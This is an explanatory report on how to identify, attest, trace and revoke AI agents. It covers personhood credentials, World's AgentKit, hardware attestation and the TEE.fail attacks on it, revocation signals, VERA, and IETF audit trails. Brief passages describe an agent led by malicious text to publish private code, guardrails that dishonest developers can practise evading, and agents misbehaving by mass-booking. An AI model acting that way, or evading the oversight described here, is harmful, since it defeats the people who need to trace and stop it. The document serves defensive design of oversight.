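A discussion forum may not need to know who its members are, as long as one person can't pose as five hundred. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) argues for a credential that proves only that its holder is a person. The paper, whose contributors came from OpenAI, Microsoft, Oxford and many other organisations, draws on research into anonymous credentials that began in the 1980s and on later blockchain projects. It applies that work to a newer problem. AI was making convincing fake people easy to create, and the group feared that websites would respond by demanding everyone's legal identity.

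Their proposal relies on two things an AI system cannot do, which are to pass as a human in the physical world and to break modern cryptography. An issuer checks people offline, perhaps using a passport or tax number, and the scheme has to meet two requirements:

- Each issuer gives a person at most one credential, and checks again from time to time to limit theft and sale.
- The person has a different pseudonym at each service. Nobody can connect the pseudonyms through the credential, even if the services and the issuer work together.

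Adler and colleagues thought this could also make agents more accountable. If an agent cheats on an online marketplace, the marketplace can suspend the principal's pseudonym so the principal can't return with a new agent. The marketplace could also notice that five rival bidders belong to one person. But the victim still doesn't know whom to sue because, as Adler and colleagues acknowledge, the credential alone doesn't identify the principal.

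Even a voluntary scheme could put pressure on people to join. Adler and colleagues expect trustworthy people to verify their agents, which would make unverified agents look suspicious. This would help honest users stand out, but people who distrust every available issuer could have no practical way to refuse.

The paper warns of several problems with issuers. An issuer may decide which services can use its credentials, and large services may decide which issuers count. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. An issuer could secretly create credentials for people who don't exist, and outsiders might struggle to notice because the credentials reveal so little about their holders. Some issuers also have their own cryptocurrency, which complicates their relationship with the people they enrol.

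Adler and colleagues therefore prefer several issuers to one. A person could then get a credential from each, which weakens the limit but doesn't remove it. With five issuers, for example, nobody could pose as more than five people without obtaining someone else's credential. Audits could help check for invented people, but they would also give the auditors some power.

### World's AgentKit

World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, verifies people with the Orb, a device that scans their irises. By March 2026 it had scanned nearly 18 million people. It launched a trial version of AgentKit, a way to attach agents to these people, on 17 March, according to Niels (2026), in *World AgentKit Explained*. Setting up an agent involves a crypto wallet, which here is mainly a key pair:

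1. Ana verifies herself at an Orb and receives a World ID in an app.
2. She registers her agent's crypto wallet in AgentBook, a public registry on a blockchain. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a verified human made the entry.
3. The agent signs a message with the wallet's key when it contacts a service.
4. The service checks the signature, looks up the wallet in AgentBook and receives an anonymous ID for the human behind it.

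World therefore vouches for the human, and each service decides how to treat a verified human. AgentLair (2026), which provides email for agents, gives each verified human three free messages, then charges one cent per message. Since all of Ana's agents are linked to the same human ID, she can't get more free messages by starting more agents.

Unlike a KYA-OS delegation, this proof contains no permissions. It shows that a human registered the wallet, but not that Ana asked for a flight to Lisbon. A thief who copies the wallet's key can pose as her agent and use up her allowance. If a service then bans the human ID, it bans Ana and all her other agents.

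Renting is a more serious problem, because the scan works as intended. A bot operator can pay people to visit an Orb and register the operator's wallets. Adler and colleagues foresaw these "authentication farms" wherever people can lend credentials unnoticed. With a limit per human, the operator has to pay another person for each extra allowance. This would hardly be worthwhile for three emails, but it might be for concert tickets.

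How well Ana can withdraw the link is less clear. According to Unchained, World later opened AgentKit to individuals, who connect agents such as Claude Code through an API key. Cancelling that key should cut off the agent. With a registered wallet, removing the registration would take effect at each service only when that service checked the wallet again, and a service that had saved the earlier result might keep accepting the agent.

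Browserbase, which runs web browsers for agents, supports AgentKit. There seems to be no public count of people who have attached an agent. The number of people who have had their irises scanned is a poor substitute, since most of them may never have tried to attach one.

### The privacy objection

Flanagan, also a co-author of the personhood paper, raised the opposite concern in December 2026. Tracking companies already follow people's browsing, but agents may reveal what people want, within what limits, and which decisions they are willing to hand over. Her example is a traveller who needs a flight that suits a medical condition, stays below a certain price and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. Those requirements would reveal much more about the traveller than a list of the airline websites she visited.

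Flanagan worries that an identifier meant to build trust in an agent could let companies combine facts about its user, even though no single company needs them all. Suppose Ana's agent uses the same decentralized identifier (DID) at an airline, a clinic, a recruiter and a housing website. A data broker that obtains all four sets of records can match them by DID and conclude that she is ill and planning to move to Lisbon for work. The recruiter may know her only by a pseudonym, but the airline has her real name, and the shared DID links that name to the other records.

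Some of the necessary tracking already exists. *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) examined the websites and apps of nine AI chat services. Several sent conversation titles, prompts or screenshots to outside companies, often with an identifier that could link them to the user.

Combining such traces has also become cheap. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built an agent that compiles a dossier on a person from online sources anyone can query. On questions about consenting volunteers' families, relationships and locations, AI agents matched professional investigators at one-eighteenth of the cost. The volunteers rated their dossiers as highly accurate and estimated that the same work would take a human a median of 30 hours. The study did not use records from agents' logins. A shared identifier would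 make the task easier still, since the investigator would no longer have to guess which records belong to the same person.

Both schemes are open to this objection. Vouched wants each agent to have an identifier that "survives across sessions, trust boundaries, and agent generations". That helps a service recognise an agent with a bad record, but it also helps a data broker recognise the same agent wherever it goes. In its own scheme, Vouched can also see which delegations are in use, because the airline's software validates them through Vouched.

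World hides Ana's name, but every service sees her agent's wallet address, and AgentBook appears to give them all the same human ID. If so, AgentKit doesn't meet the second requirement of Adler and colleagues. Browserbase notes that the same wallet can also make payments. The payments are recorded on a public blockchain, so anyone who knows the address can look them up.

*How to Count AIs*, a 2026 paper, argues for identification on the grounds that courts cannot hold anyone accountable for harm done by AI agents without working out which agent did what. Flanagan accepts the point about liability. The two positions are compatible if somebody can connect an agent's act to a person when necessary, without the companies it visits being able to do so routinely.

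### Three ways to limit the link

**Separate identifiers.** Ana's wallet could use a different identifier for each company, as AAuth's person server does. NIST's identity guidelines cover this approach, and under them any decision to let several services share an identifier should consider whether the user understands the grouping. Separate identifiers are easy to create, and each company can still block the identifier it knows. They protect Ana best while her agent is comparing fares. When it buys a ticket, the airline needs her name and payment details, which other companies can match against their own records.

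Separate identifiers make it harder to block a bad agent across services. If the airline catches an agent making fraudulent bookings, it can't usefully warn a hotel, because the hotel knows the agent by a different identifier. Somebody with a list of all the identifiers could block the agent at both and help an investigator, but could also track Ana from one service to another.

**Unlinkable proofs.** A zero-knowledge proof can remove the need for that list, but it complicates revocation. *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele) describes a common method for ordinary verifiable credentials. The issuer publishes a long string of ones and zeros, with one position for each credential. To revoke Ana's credential, the issuer changes her zero to a one. The airline downloads the whole string, so the issuer can't tell which credential it is checking. But the airline has to know Ana's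 position in the string, and if she gives the same position to a hotel, the two companies have a shared identifier again.

Her wallet could instead prove that her position contains a zero without revealing the position, but this takes more computation and all parties need software that supports it. Adler and colleagues suggest short expiry times, which reduce how much revocation data the issuer has to store. The agent can then continue until its credential expires, as in AIMS. If the scheme works as designed, nobody, including an investigator, can use the credential to find Ana, however serious the harm.

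**Disclosure only after harm.** Ana could give the airline her name in encrypted form, and an independent organisation would hold the key and decrypt the name only under certain conditions, such as a court order. Of the three options, this is the best for investigation, and it lets the airline pursue Ana over an unpaid $640 ticket. This doesn't stop the agent in the meantime, so the airline still needs a way to block it.

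The drawback is that anyone who holds the key can identify Ana. A thief could steal it, and a government could demand it or widen the definition of harm to include criticising the government. Splitting the key between organisations in different countries would make theft and government misuse harder, but it would also slow legitimate investigations.

For less serious trouble, the airline may not need a name. Under a proposal in IETF slides on Google's reCAPTCHA, which helps websites detect bots, websites would report bad interactions to the company operating the agent. The company could then warn or suspend the customer without telling the website who the customer is. It has a reason to act because bad customers damage its reputation with websites, but a dishonest company could ignore the reports. If Ana runs an agent on her own laptop, there is no such company to receive them.

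## Attestation: proving what software an agent is running

Even if the airline knows Ana is behind an agent, it may not know what software is acting for her. Remote attestation replaces the operator's claim about the software with signed evidence from the machine, usually from a chip the operator cannot reprogram.

### How remote attestation works

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, describe the IETF's general model. The machine that has to prove something, called the attester, produces evidence. A verifier judges the evidence, and the relying party decides what to do with the verdict. Suppose the ticket seller wants to show the airline that its sub-agent is running release 4.2:

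1. As the seller's server starts, each layer of software takes a fingerprint of the next one before starting it. Code fixed in the hardware measures the program that loads the operating system, that program measures the operating system, and the operating system measures the agent's software.
2. The verifier sends a random number. A security chip signs the fingerprints together with that number, so the server can't reuse old evidence.
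3. The verifier checks the signature, using a statement from the chip's maker that the key belongs to genuine hardware. It then compares the fingerprints with those expected for release 4.2, called reference values.
4. The verifier sends the airline its result, and the airline decides whether to sell the seat.

One organisation can fill several of these roles. The airline could be its own verifier, but it would need reference values for every release of every agent that might call. If it uses a specialist instead, it has to trust the specialist's judgement. Under AIMS, the employer's system can check such evidence before issuing a credential, so the airline learns of the check only indirectly.

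The evidence must also come from the software that sends the booking. Otherwise, an operator could produce evidence on a server running the claimed software and send requests from a different server running something else. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), guidance from an industry group, describes a common solution. The agent runs in a trusted execution environment, which the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the owner's other software. A key pair is generated there, and the signed evidence covers the public key as well as the fingerprints. An attestation service then issues a short-lived credential for that key. This also helps to tell copies of an agent apart. Anyone with a model's weights can run many copies at once, and Otsuka and colleagues point out that nobody can enforce a copy's uniqueness without tying it to hardware.

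Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, explains why an agent's own signed log cannot prove what software the agent is running. If an operator secretly replaces an audited model, the log can still be complete and correctly signed, because the software under suspicion writes it. Sokolov proposes adding a fingerprint of each action's outcome to the hardware's signed evidence.

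In a small test, Sokolov's verifier accepted the expected state, flagged a changed model fingerprint, and rejected both old evidence and an altered outcome. But the test simulated the security chip in software and used a placeholder for the model's fingerprint. It therefore showed that the parts work together, but didn't test whether real hardware would resist a dishonest owner.

### What a measurement can cover

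| Part of the agent | Can its machine measure it? | What the airline still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Program and tools | Yes | Whether they contain flaws |
| Settings and standing instructions | Yes | How the model will interpret them |
| Open model weights | Yes | What the model will do with a given input |
| Secret model weights on the same machine | Yes | What the fingerprint stands for, unless somebody vouches for it |
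| A model reached through another company's API | No | Which model answered |
| The effect of text the agent reads later | No | Whether that text has misled the agent |

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) simulates a check on the first few of these. Before each call to the model, its software compares the model, the tools and a fingerprint of the standing instructions with the approved versions, and rejects the request if anything differs. The simulation uses no hardware evidence. It also doesn't repeat the check for agents the request reaches later, so the airline would learn nothing about the ticket seller's agent from a check on Ana's.

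A fingerprint of secret weights means little to an outsider, who has nothing to compare it with. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes having an auditing program test the weights inside a trusted execution environment. The resulting certificate could, for example, link the weights' fingerprint to a score for resisting malicious instructions. The airline could then check, without seeing the weights, that the agent has loaded the ones that were tested.

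Many agents send their questions to a model on another company's servers. The agent's machine can attest to the program that sent a question, but not to the server that replied. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a notarised record of the encrypted connection, which proves that a reply came from the model company's server and that nobody altered it. Calls made this way typically took less than three times as long as ordinary ones. The airline would still have to trust the model company about which model produced the reply.

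Malicious text is a harder problem because reading it doesn't change the software's fingerprint. The agent in the 2025 GitHub incident could have passed attestation while it was publishing private code. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting to an agent's observed actions by checking them against limits derived from its authorised job. That would be more useful to the airline, but somebody would have to write the limits.

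### What two working systems cost

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets users detect when a company advertises a safety check but doesn't run it. The developer publishes the code of a guardrail, a program that screens an agent's inputs and outputs, and runs it in a trusted execution environment on Amazon's cloud. The agent runs under the guardrail's control, and the agent's instructions stay secret. When a user wants proof, Amazon's system signs fingerprints of the guardrail and the reply.

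The researchers changed the guardrail's code 10 times, the signed evidence 100 times and the reply 100 times, and verification caught every change. Signatures and fingerprints exist to expose such changes, so this mostly shows that the team implemented them correctly. The secure hardware made guardrail checks and replies take 25% to 38% longer, and signing added about a tenth of a second. The server cost over 18 times as much as a small ordinary one, but still only $0.192 an hour, or about $140 a month.

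A larger problem is that one of the guardrails, Llama Guard 3, caught just 54% of unsafe examples, and the evidence is equally valid when it misses one. The team also reached Llama Guard through an outside API, so the evidence covered the code that called the model but not the model itself. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can practise getting around it. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their method as proof of safety.

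These problems are smaller for simple rules. If the ticket seller ran its agent behind a public program that blocks any order above $640, the airline could read the rule and check that the program was running.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) also puts the model on secure hardware. Its system, Omega, runs several agents in one protected virtual machine on an AMD processor, and an open-weight Llama model on an Nvidia H100 chip. Omega's attestation reports cover the agent, the model and the user's policy, which Omega enforces outside the agent's own software. A policy can limit how often an agent calls a tool, which would stop a loop of forty bookings.

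Attestation took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent. Omega can save most of those results, but each new input and output adds about 0.2 seconds. Excluding measurement time, each step of a task took 7% longer than on ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than in containers, a lighter way to separate programs. The prototype lacked part of the planned isolation between the agents and the software supervising them, so these results are better evidence of Omega's speed than of its security.

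The team also used automated software to prove that a user who successfully checks a report can trust that a genuine copy of Omega produced the result. The proof assumes that the hardware's evidence is sound. Two months before the paper appeared, other researchers had shown how that assumption could fail for the same AMD and Nvidia technologies.

### The 2025 attacks on secure hardware

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from servers with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, which are meant to protect a virtual machine from whoever runs the server. The attack requires physical access and equipment costing under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the stolen keys can include those that sign attestation evidence, even on fully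 updated machines. An attacker can also use these keys to defeat Nvidia's protection for AI chips. A slightly earlier attack, Battering RAM, broke Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP with a $50 device, according to SecurityWeek.

An operator with a stolen signing key could produce valid evidence that an agent is running release 4.2 when it is running different software. Unlike web certificates, attestation evidence doesn't normally appear in any public log where outsiders could notice a forgery.

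The chip makers replied that their products were never meant to withstand such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) reaffirmed that position, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) said there would be no fix for Battering RAM. AMD has made at least one exception, since its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from December 2025 for another flaw that requires physical access. AMD also fixes flaws that an administrator could exploit without physical access, such as the one in its *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*.

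The makers' position is reasonable for a large data centre, where few people can get near a server, although customers still have to trust the company that runs it. It is much weaker for an agent on an untrusted owner's machine, because the owner always has physical access and $1,000 is a small expense if the agent handles other people's money. Grigor and colleagues treat the owner as the main adversary, and cite developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain.

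A verifier could accept evidence only from machines in known data centres. This would make the attacks harder, but it would also exclude people who run agents on their own hardware, however honest they are.

### Web Environment Integrity

A similar dispute over whom to exclude had already arisen in 2023, when Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have let a website request attestation of a visitor's browser. The browser would pass the request to a checking service, typically one supplied with the operating system, such as Google Play on Android. The service would check whether the device was genuine and return a signed token containing the result and the browser's identity. The site could tie the token to one request, so nobody could use it for another.

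The engineers wanted to help sites detect fake advertising clicks, fake accounts, cheating in games and infected devices. Sites already tried to do this by collecting many small details about each visitor's device, which also makes people easier to track. A short signed verdict might have revealed less about each visitor.

Mozilla opposed the proposal, arguing that any browser that follows common web standards should be able to take part, and that attempts to detect non-human visitors could obstruct assistive technology, archives and search engines. Vivaldi, a small browser maker, objected that a browser's access would depend on approval from a checking service that might belong to a competitor. On Android, the service would have belonged to Google, which makes Chrome. Other critics feared that sites would turn away anyone without a token.

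Google's engineers had seen this danger and considered withholding the token from qualifying browsers on a small share of visits, so that a site that insisted on tokens would lose real customers. This might have worked, but they had not committed to it, and sites that wanted tokens to fight fraud would have had a reason to press for its removal.

Google dropped the proposal in November 2023 in favour of a narrower scheme for media embedded in Android apps, so we don't know whether approved browsers would have become compulsory. The tokens would have been a poor way to tell agents from people, since an agent controlling Ana's ordinary copy of Chrome could have passed and a person using an obscure browser might have failed.

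### Play Integrity and phones without Google's approval

Google did deploy a similar check for Android apps. Play Integrity, which replaced an older service called SafetyNet, lets an app request a verdict from Google on whether the app is the version that Google Play distributes and whether the phone runs a version of Android that Google has certified. The app passes the verdict to its maker's server, and the maker decides how to respond. Some banking apps refuse to work on phones that fail.

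GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, fails the standard device check because Google has not certified it. Its users can't make contactless payments with Google Wallet, and some banking apps don't work for them. Its developers complain that a certified phone can pass the same check after years without security updates. Since 2025, Google's strictest level has required a recent update on newer versions of Android, but GrapheneOS can't reach that level either. Phones without Google's software, such as Huawei's recent models, don't get a normal verdict.

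Banks have a reason to check a phone's software, because malware with full control of the phone may be able to read whatever a banking app displays. A bank can't inspect each customer's phone itself, but Google's certification is only a rough guide to whether a phone is secure.

Android also lets a bank's app examine the phone's hardware evidence directly instead of relying on Google's list, and GrapheneOS publishes the key fingerprints that a bank would need to recognise GrapheneOS phones. Some app makers have added these fingerprints to their own lists. For the others, using Google's list is less work, and that convenience gives Google much of its influence over which operating systems people can use.

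### Which claims help an overseer

Attestation is most useful when an overseer chooses what to check. Ana's employer could record the fingerprints of the releases it has approved and find out quickly if somebody replaced the model. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that a failed check immediately block the agent from high-impact actions and trigger revocation, which would let the employer stop the agent. A regulator could similarly check that an operator still runs the model the regulator audited, though the operator should not have physical access to the machine.

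Evidence that an agent's actions are limited can also help an unfamiliar agent gain acceptance. The airline could accept an agent it had never heard of if attested code restricted that agent to one purchase of up to $640. This works only if the code is public, so that others can calculate the expected fingerprint, and if verifiers are willing to add a newcomer's code to their lists.

An overseer learns much less from a verdict that a phone, browser or agent is an approved product, because an approved agent can still book forty seats and an unapproved one may be harmless. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) likewise argues that knowing an agent runs on verified hardware is not enough to govern it. The company that grants approval gains influence even when the verdict is uninformative, especially if that company sells a competing product. Hardware makers benefit too, and one of the two editors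 of the coalition's guidance works for Intel. If the airline is mainly worried about unpaid bookings, requiring payment in advance or the name of a responsible company would protect it better than requiring proof that the agent runs on an approved chip.

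## Which designs let people trace and stop an agent

If an attestation check shows that somebody has replaced the software behind Ana's agent, her employer has to stop the agent and find out what it has done and who is responsible for it. The airline has a similar problem when forty bookings arrive from an agent it doesn't know. Both need records that somebody set up beforehand.

### What the governance proposals would record

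Researchers proposed such records in 2024 and early 2025, before most of today's agent protocols existed. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) suggest giving an ID to each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. They compare this with aviation, where an ID identifies a particular Boeing 747 and also leads to information about other planes of its type. The company that deploys the system could issue the ID and store the information linked to it. Anyone about to deal with the instance could look up, for example, whether the system has a safety certificate. The ID would also show whom to investigate after an accident and whom to ask to shut down a malfunctioning system.

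*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared systems outside the agent. Some would link the agent to a legal person or certify claims about its behaviour. Others would let an overseer intervene, collect incident reports, or undo the agent's actions.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) puts most of the record into three signed tokens. One comes from the user's login provider and identifies the user, another describes the agent, and a delegation token refers to both and states what the user allows the agent to do. The service that receives the tokens can read them and trace a request back to the user, so the airline would learn more about Ana than in most modes of AAuth.

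Together, the proposals require revocation, provenance (a record of the software and the chain of delegation behind an act) and human-principal binding (a checkable link to the person or organisation responsible). They also point to the need for an overseer to know how to reach whoever controls the machine the agent runs on, which no credential can supply. Revoking an agent's credentials shuts it out of other people's systems, but the process keeps running, may use a password it has found elsewhere, and can be switched off only by whoever controls the machine.

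NIST has been working on similar questions for companies. In February Booth and colleagues asked whether the data describing an agent's identity should be fixed or change with each task, and whether that identity should be tied to particular hardware, software or an organisation. On 27 October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out design principles. These are guidance for builders, and the airline can't tell from a credential whether a builder followed them.

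### How much an agent does before it stops

The number of acts a misbehaving agent completes depends on its speed, on how long nobody notices, and on how long services keep accepting its credential after that:

acts completed = rate × (detection time + time until the credential is refused)

Suppose an agent makes 2 requests a second. Somebody notices a problem after 60 seconds and withdraws the agent's permission, but its token has an hour left and services accept it until it expires. The agent stays active for 60 + 3,600 = 3,660 seconds and completes 7,320 requests. If the services instead receive a signal that permission was withdrawn and stop accepting the token within 5 seconds, the agent stays active for 65 seconds and completes 130 requests.

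| How access ends | Time until refusal | Acts completed |
|---|---|---|
| Services obey a signal | 5 seconds | 130 |
| A five-minute token expires | 5 minutes | 720 |
| A one-hour token expires | 1 hour | 7,320 |
| A 24-hour agent token expires, as AAuth permits | 24 hours | 172,920 |

The expiry rows are worst cases because they assume a brand-new token. On average, half the token's life would already have passed, which lowers the one-hour figure to 3,720. The 5 seconds is also an assumption.

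With a fast signal, 120 of the 130 acts happen before anybody notices, so better monitoring would help more than a faster signal. In the Drift theft, at least twelve days passed before Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens, so a signal that took five seconds instead of an hour would have made little difference.

In the airline example, an agent buying one seat every five seconds gets all forty before a new five-minute token expires. A signal would stop it at 13 seats, and a limit of one purchase per credential would stop it after the first, even if nobody was watching. But the formula counts every act equally, so it helps little with an agent whose first act is to delete a database.

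### Shared revocation signals

The Shared Signals Framework, an OpenID standard, lets one organisation tell another that a user's or program's access has changed. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), written by a group that studies threats to agents, suggests it as one way to share security events in real time. If the airline used it with Ana's employer, it would work roughly like this:

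1. The airline subscribes to the employer's notices and says which kinds it wants.
2. The employer's security team withdraws the agent's access. The employer's server signs a short notice that names the agent and the event.
3. The server sends the notice straight away, or the airline collects it the next time it checks.
4. The airline verifies the signature, ends the agent's session and refuses its tokens.

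The airline can also request a test message to check whether the channel still works. Otherwise, it can't tell whether a notice was blocked or never sent. Browsers that assumed a web certificate was valid when they got no reply accepted certificates that had been revoked. If the test message doesn't arrive, the airline could, for instance, refuse expensive purchases from that employer.

Subscriptions suit companies that already deal with each other. An airline that gets requests from thousands of employers would have to subscribe to each of them, and an employer may not know every service its agents have visited. The airline also has to recognise the agent in the notice, which it can't do if it knows the agent only by a pseudonym.

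Alternatively, the airline can ask the issuer at every request whether the token is still valid. The OpenID Foundation's group recommends either this or active revocation lists, so that services can refuse a token before it expires. Asking every time brings the delay between revoking a token and refusing it close to zero, but it has the same speed, reliability and privacy problems as OCSP had for web certificates.

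### Renewals and sub-agents

Cancelling an agent's current token achieves little if the agent can get another, because there is then no upper limit on the time until its credential is refused. The employer therefore has to stop renewals first and then cancel the tokens already in circulation. The OpenID Foundation group warns that an agent may still hold working refresh tokens after its task is finished. Its members have also seen companies store four-month tokens for agents to use, and these tokens are permanent keys in practice.

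Sub-agents are harder to reach. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that a sub-agent can carry on after the main agent has changed its plan, and that a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown. If Ana cancels her trip, the ticket seller's sub-agent may already have its own token. That token names the sub-agent, so a notice about Ana's agent may match nothing in the airline's records. The employer has to tell the seller, which has to tell the airline. Each step adds a delay, and the notice goes no further if a company ignores it.

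*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes a single layer that would manage sessions and revocation across agent protocols. Companies would not have to pass notices to one another, but every company would have to join, and somebody would have to run the layer.

### VERA: agents with more than one grant

Cutting off every sub-agent can also stop agents that are still authorised. Suppose the travel desk and the events team at Ana's company each let the same booking agent use the company's airline account, and the booking agent passes some of its work to the ticket seller's sub-agent. If the events team withdraws its grant after the conference, the booking agent should keep working because the travel desk still authorises it.

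Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat the grants as arrows in a graph. An agent has authority as long as at least one unbroken path of arrows leads to it from a trusted starting point, here the company. If G is the whole graph, e is the withdrawn grant and reach(G) is the set of agents that such paths can reach, the agents that should lose authority are:

reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

The backslash means "without". So VERA lists every party the company's authority reaches, removes the grant, lists every party the authority still reaches, and revokes those that appear only on the first list. When the events team withdraws its grant, the booking agent and the sub-agent are on both lists, so VERA revokes neither. A system that cuts off everything below the withdrawn grant would disable both and interrupt the travel desk's work.

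A system that follows grants only inside one company can make the opposite mistake. If the travel desk's grant were withdrawn, the system would cut off the booking agent but miss the sub-agent at the ticket seller, whose authority came through the same grant.

When two parties withdraw grants at the same time, the system has to remove both grants from the graph before recalculating which agents to revoke. If the travel desk and the events team both withdraw their grants, and the system checks each withdrawal against the original graph, it finds a surviving path each time and revokes nobody. In random graphs, combining the results of separate checks missed at least one agent in about 21% of sampled cases.

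The main test used LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents. It ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each and recorded 2,000 signed grants. Thirteen of the combinations contained an agent with more than one grant. In all 320 withdrawals where a shared agent had another valid grant, VERA preserved the agent and the downward cut disabled it. Across 1,960 withdrawals, the downward cut revoked exactly the right agents 35.7% of the time, and a search limited to one organisation did so 49% of the time.

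VERA's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers used VERA's own formula to define the right answers. The rates for the other methods depend on the workflows the researchers wrote, so they don't show how often real companies would make these mistakes. The more practical result is that a service can check a revocation from signed evidence without asking a central server. The check took just under half a second for a graph of 2,000 agents, and the service has to run it only when a revocation arrives.

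VERA doesn't cover how notice of a revocation spreads, which determines most of the time it takes to stop an agent. It also doesn't cover actions that need two approvals, because its rule treats grants as alternatives. Preserving a shared agent is right when somebody withdraws a permission, but wrong when the agent itself is misbehaving. If the booking agent starts buying forty seats, for example, the company should revoke the agent and all its grants.

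### An audit trail across companies

Stopping an agent doesn't show which company made the mistake. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a user who asks for a cheap flight and gets a non-cancellable business-class ticket. The fault could lie with the user's agent, the booking agency's or the airline's, and each company's ordinary logs record only part of what happened.

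Their IETF draft, last revised on 7 September, proposes four kinds of record. An interaction record contains what the user asked for or approved, and a delegation record shows who passed authority to whom. An authorization transition record shows each change in permissions, including revocation, so an auditor can work out what was allowed at a given moment. An action record describes what happened at the point where it took effect. A shared number connects them all. With the draft's provisional field names, the record of Ana's agent hiring the sub-agent might be:

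```json
{
  "event_id": "del-789",
  "trace_id": "trace-lisbon",
  "parent_id": "int-001",
  "timestamp": "2026-12-05T12:01:00Z",
  "type": "delegation",
  "delegator": { "type": "agent", "id": "travel-4821" },
  "delegatee": { "type": "agent", "id": "ticket-agent-7" },
  "scope": ["flights:book"],
  "constraints": { "expires_at": "2026-12-05T12:30:00Z" }
}
```

"trace_id" is the shared number, and "parent_id" points to Ana's original request. If that request specified economy class but this record doesn't, suspicion falls on Ana's agent. If the record does include the restriction and the sub-agent still ordered business class, the ticket seller would need to explain the order.

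An agent that writes its own history could falsify it, so Kühlewind and Birkholz want a separate service to sign and store the records. An auditor can also check what the agents report against the airline's own record. For important actions, the parties can register a fingerprint of each record in an append-only log, much as certificate authorities do, and attach attestation evidence. The draft also lets each agent's operator run its own store, which is easier to set up but requires an auditor to trust the operator more.

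The system works after the fact, so it would not stop the forty bookings. Kühlewind and Birkholz also acknowledge that it doesn't help if a service refuses to record what happened, or if all the operators collude. The shared number creates a privacy risk, since companies could use it to link Ana's activities. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting it for auditors, or using different numbers where services don't need to match records.

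The proposal has moved slowly through the IETF. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked in May for a meeting of up to two hours to form a working group, and expected about 100 people. The IETF declined the request on 6 July. Its public history of the request gives no reason, but the subject overlaps with at least six existing groups, including OAuth and WIMSE, which were already short of volunteers.

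The IETF held a meeting in San Francisco in November. The agenda excluded presentations of solution drafts. It allotted three speakers five minutes each to present use cases, including consumers' agents and company cloud systems, and half an hour to discuss the proposed group's scope and charter. The IETF uses such meetings to gauge support for the work, and its leadership decides afterwards whether to create a group. The leadership does not seem to have published a decision by early December, so the meeting apparently settled neither the record format nor who will write it.

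### Why approvals become automatic

A record that leads back to Ana is most useful if she made a decision. That is doubtful if she clicks "allow" without reading, a risk NIST warns about. The OpenID Foundation group expects people to approve requests reflexively when an agent takes hundreds or thousands of actions per session.

If an agent asks 300 times and Ana spends ten seconds on each request, she spends 50 minutes supervising a task she delegated to save time. Nearly all the requests are harmless, so "allow" is nearly always the right answer, and refusing interrupts the work. After a while she stops reading the requests and may miss a harmful one that looks like the others.

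The group recommends that people set rules in advance, such as what an agent may do and when it must stop and ask. The authorization system should enforce these rules, because an agent can misread or ignore an instruction. Ana might allow any economy fare up to $640 and ask to see only the exceptions. She would have fewer requests to review, but she would be relying on having set a sensible limit. Someone tired of reviewing exceptions could raise the limit to $10,000, which would let the agent buy almost any economy fare without asking.

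Sometimes the link leads to the wrong person. Members of the group report that insurance companies have agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters, so the records attribute the decisions to people who may never have seen the claims. If an agent serves a chat channel with twelve members who have different permissions, existing standards can't express whose permissions apply. Limiting the agent to what all twelve may do is safe, but may leave it able to do almost nothing. If it may do whatever any one of them may do, a junior employee can use it to read the finance director's files.

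### How the cases compare

| Case | Revocation | Provenance | Human-principal binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web certificates | Browser makers can drop an authority, but cancelling one certificate often fails | Public logs show who issued each certificate | Usually only a domain name |
| OAuth 2.0 | Each service can cancel its own tokens | Names the app, but a bearer token can't tell it from a thief | The account holder who approved |
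| AIMS | Short lifetimes and optional signals | Required logs, which investigators must combine across companies | User and agent named in the token |
| MCP | As in OAuth, server by server | The app's web address, which all copies share | The account holder, if the server requires login |
| Web Bot Auth | A site can block an operator at once, but a stolen key may work for a day | The operator's domain | None |
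| AP2 mandates | Mostly expiry, or a request to the agent's software | Signed limits, orders and receipts | Signature of the user or the agent's provider |
| Personal credentials | KYA-OS checks each request; AgentKit is less certain | A signed delegation in KYA-OS, no task in AgentKit | From a password to a verified person, or an anonymous human |
| Attestation | None, though a failed check can trigger it | The software that started, if the hardware is sound | None |

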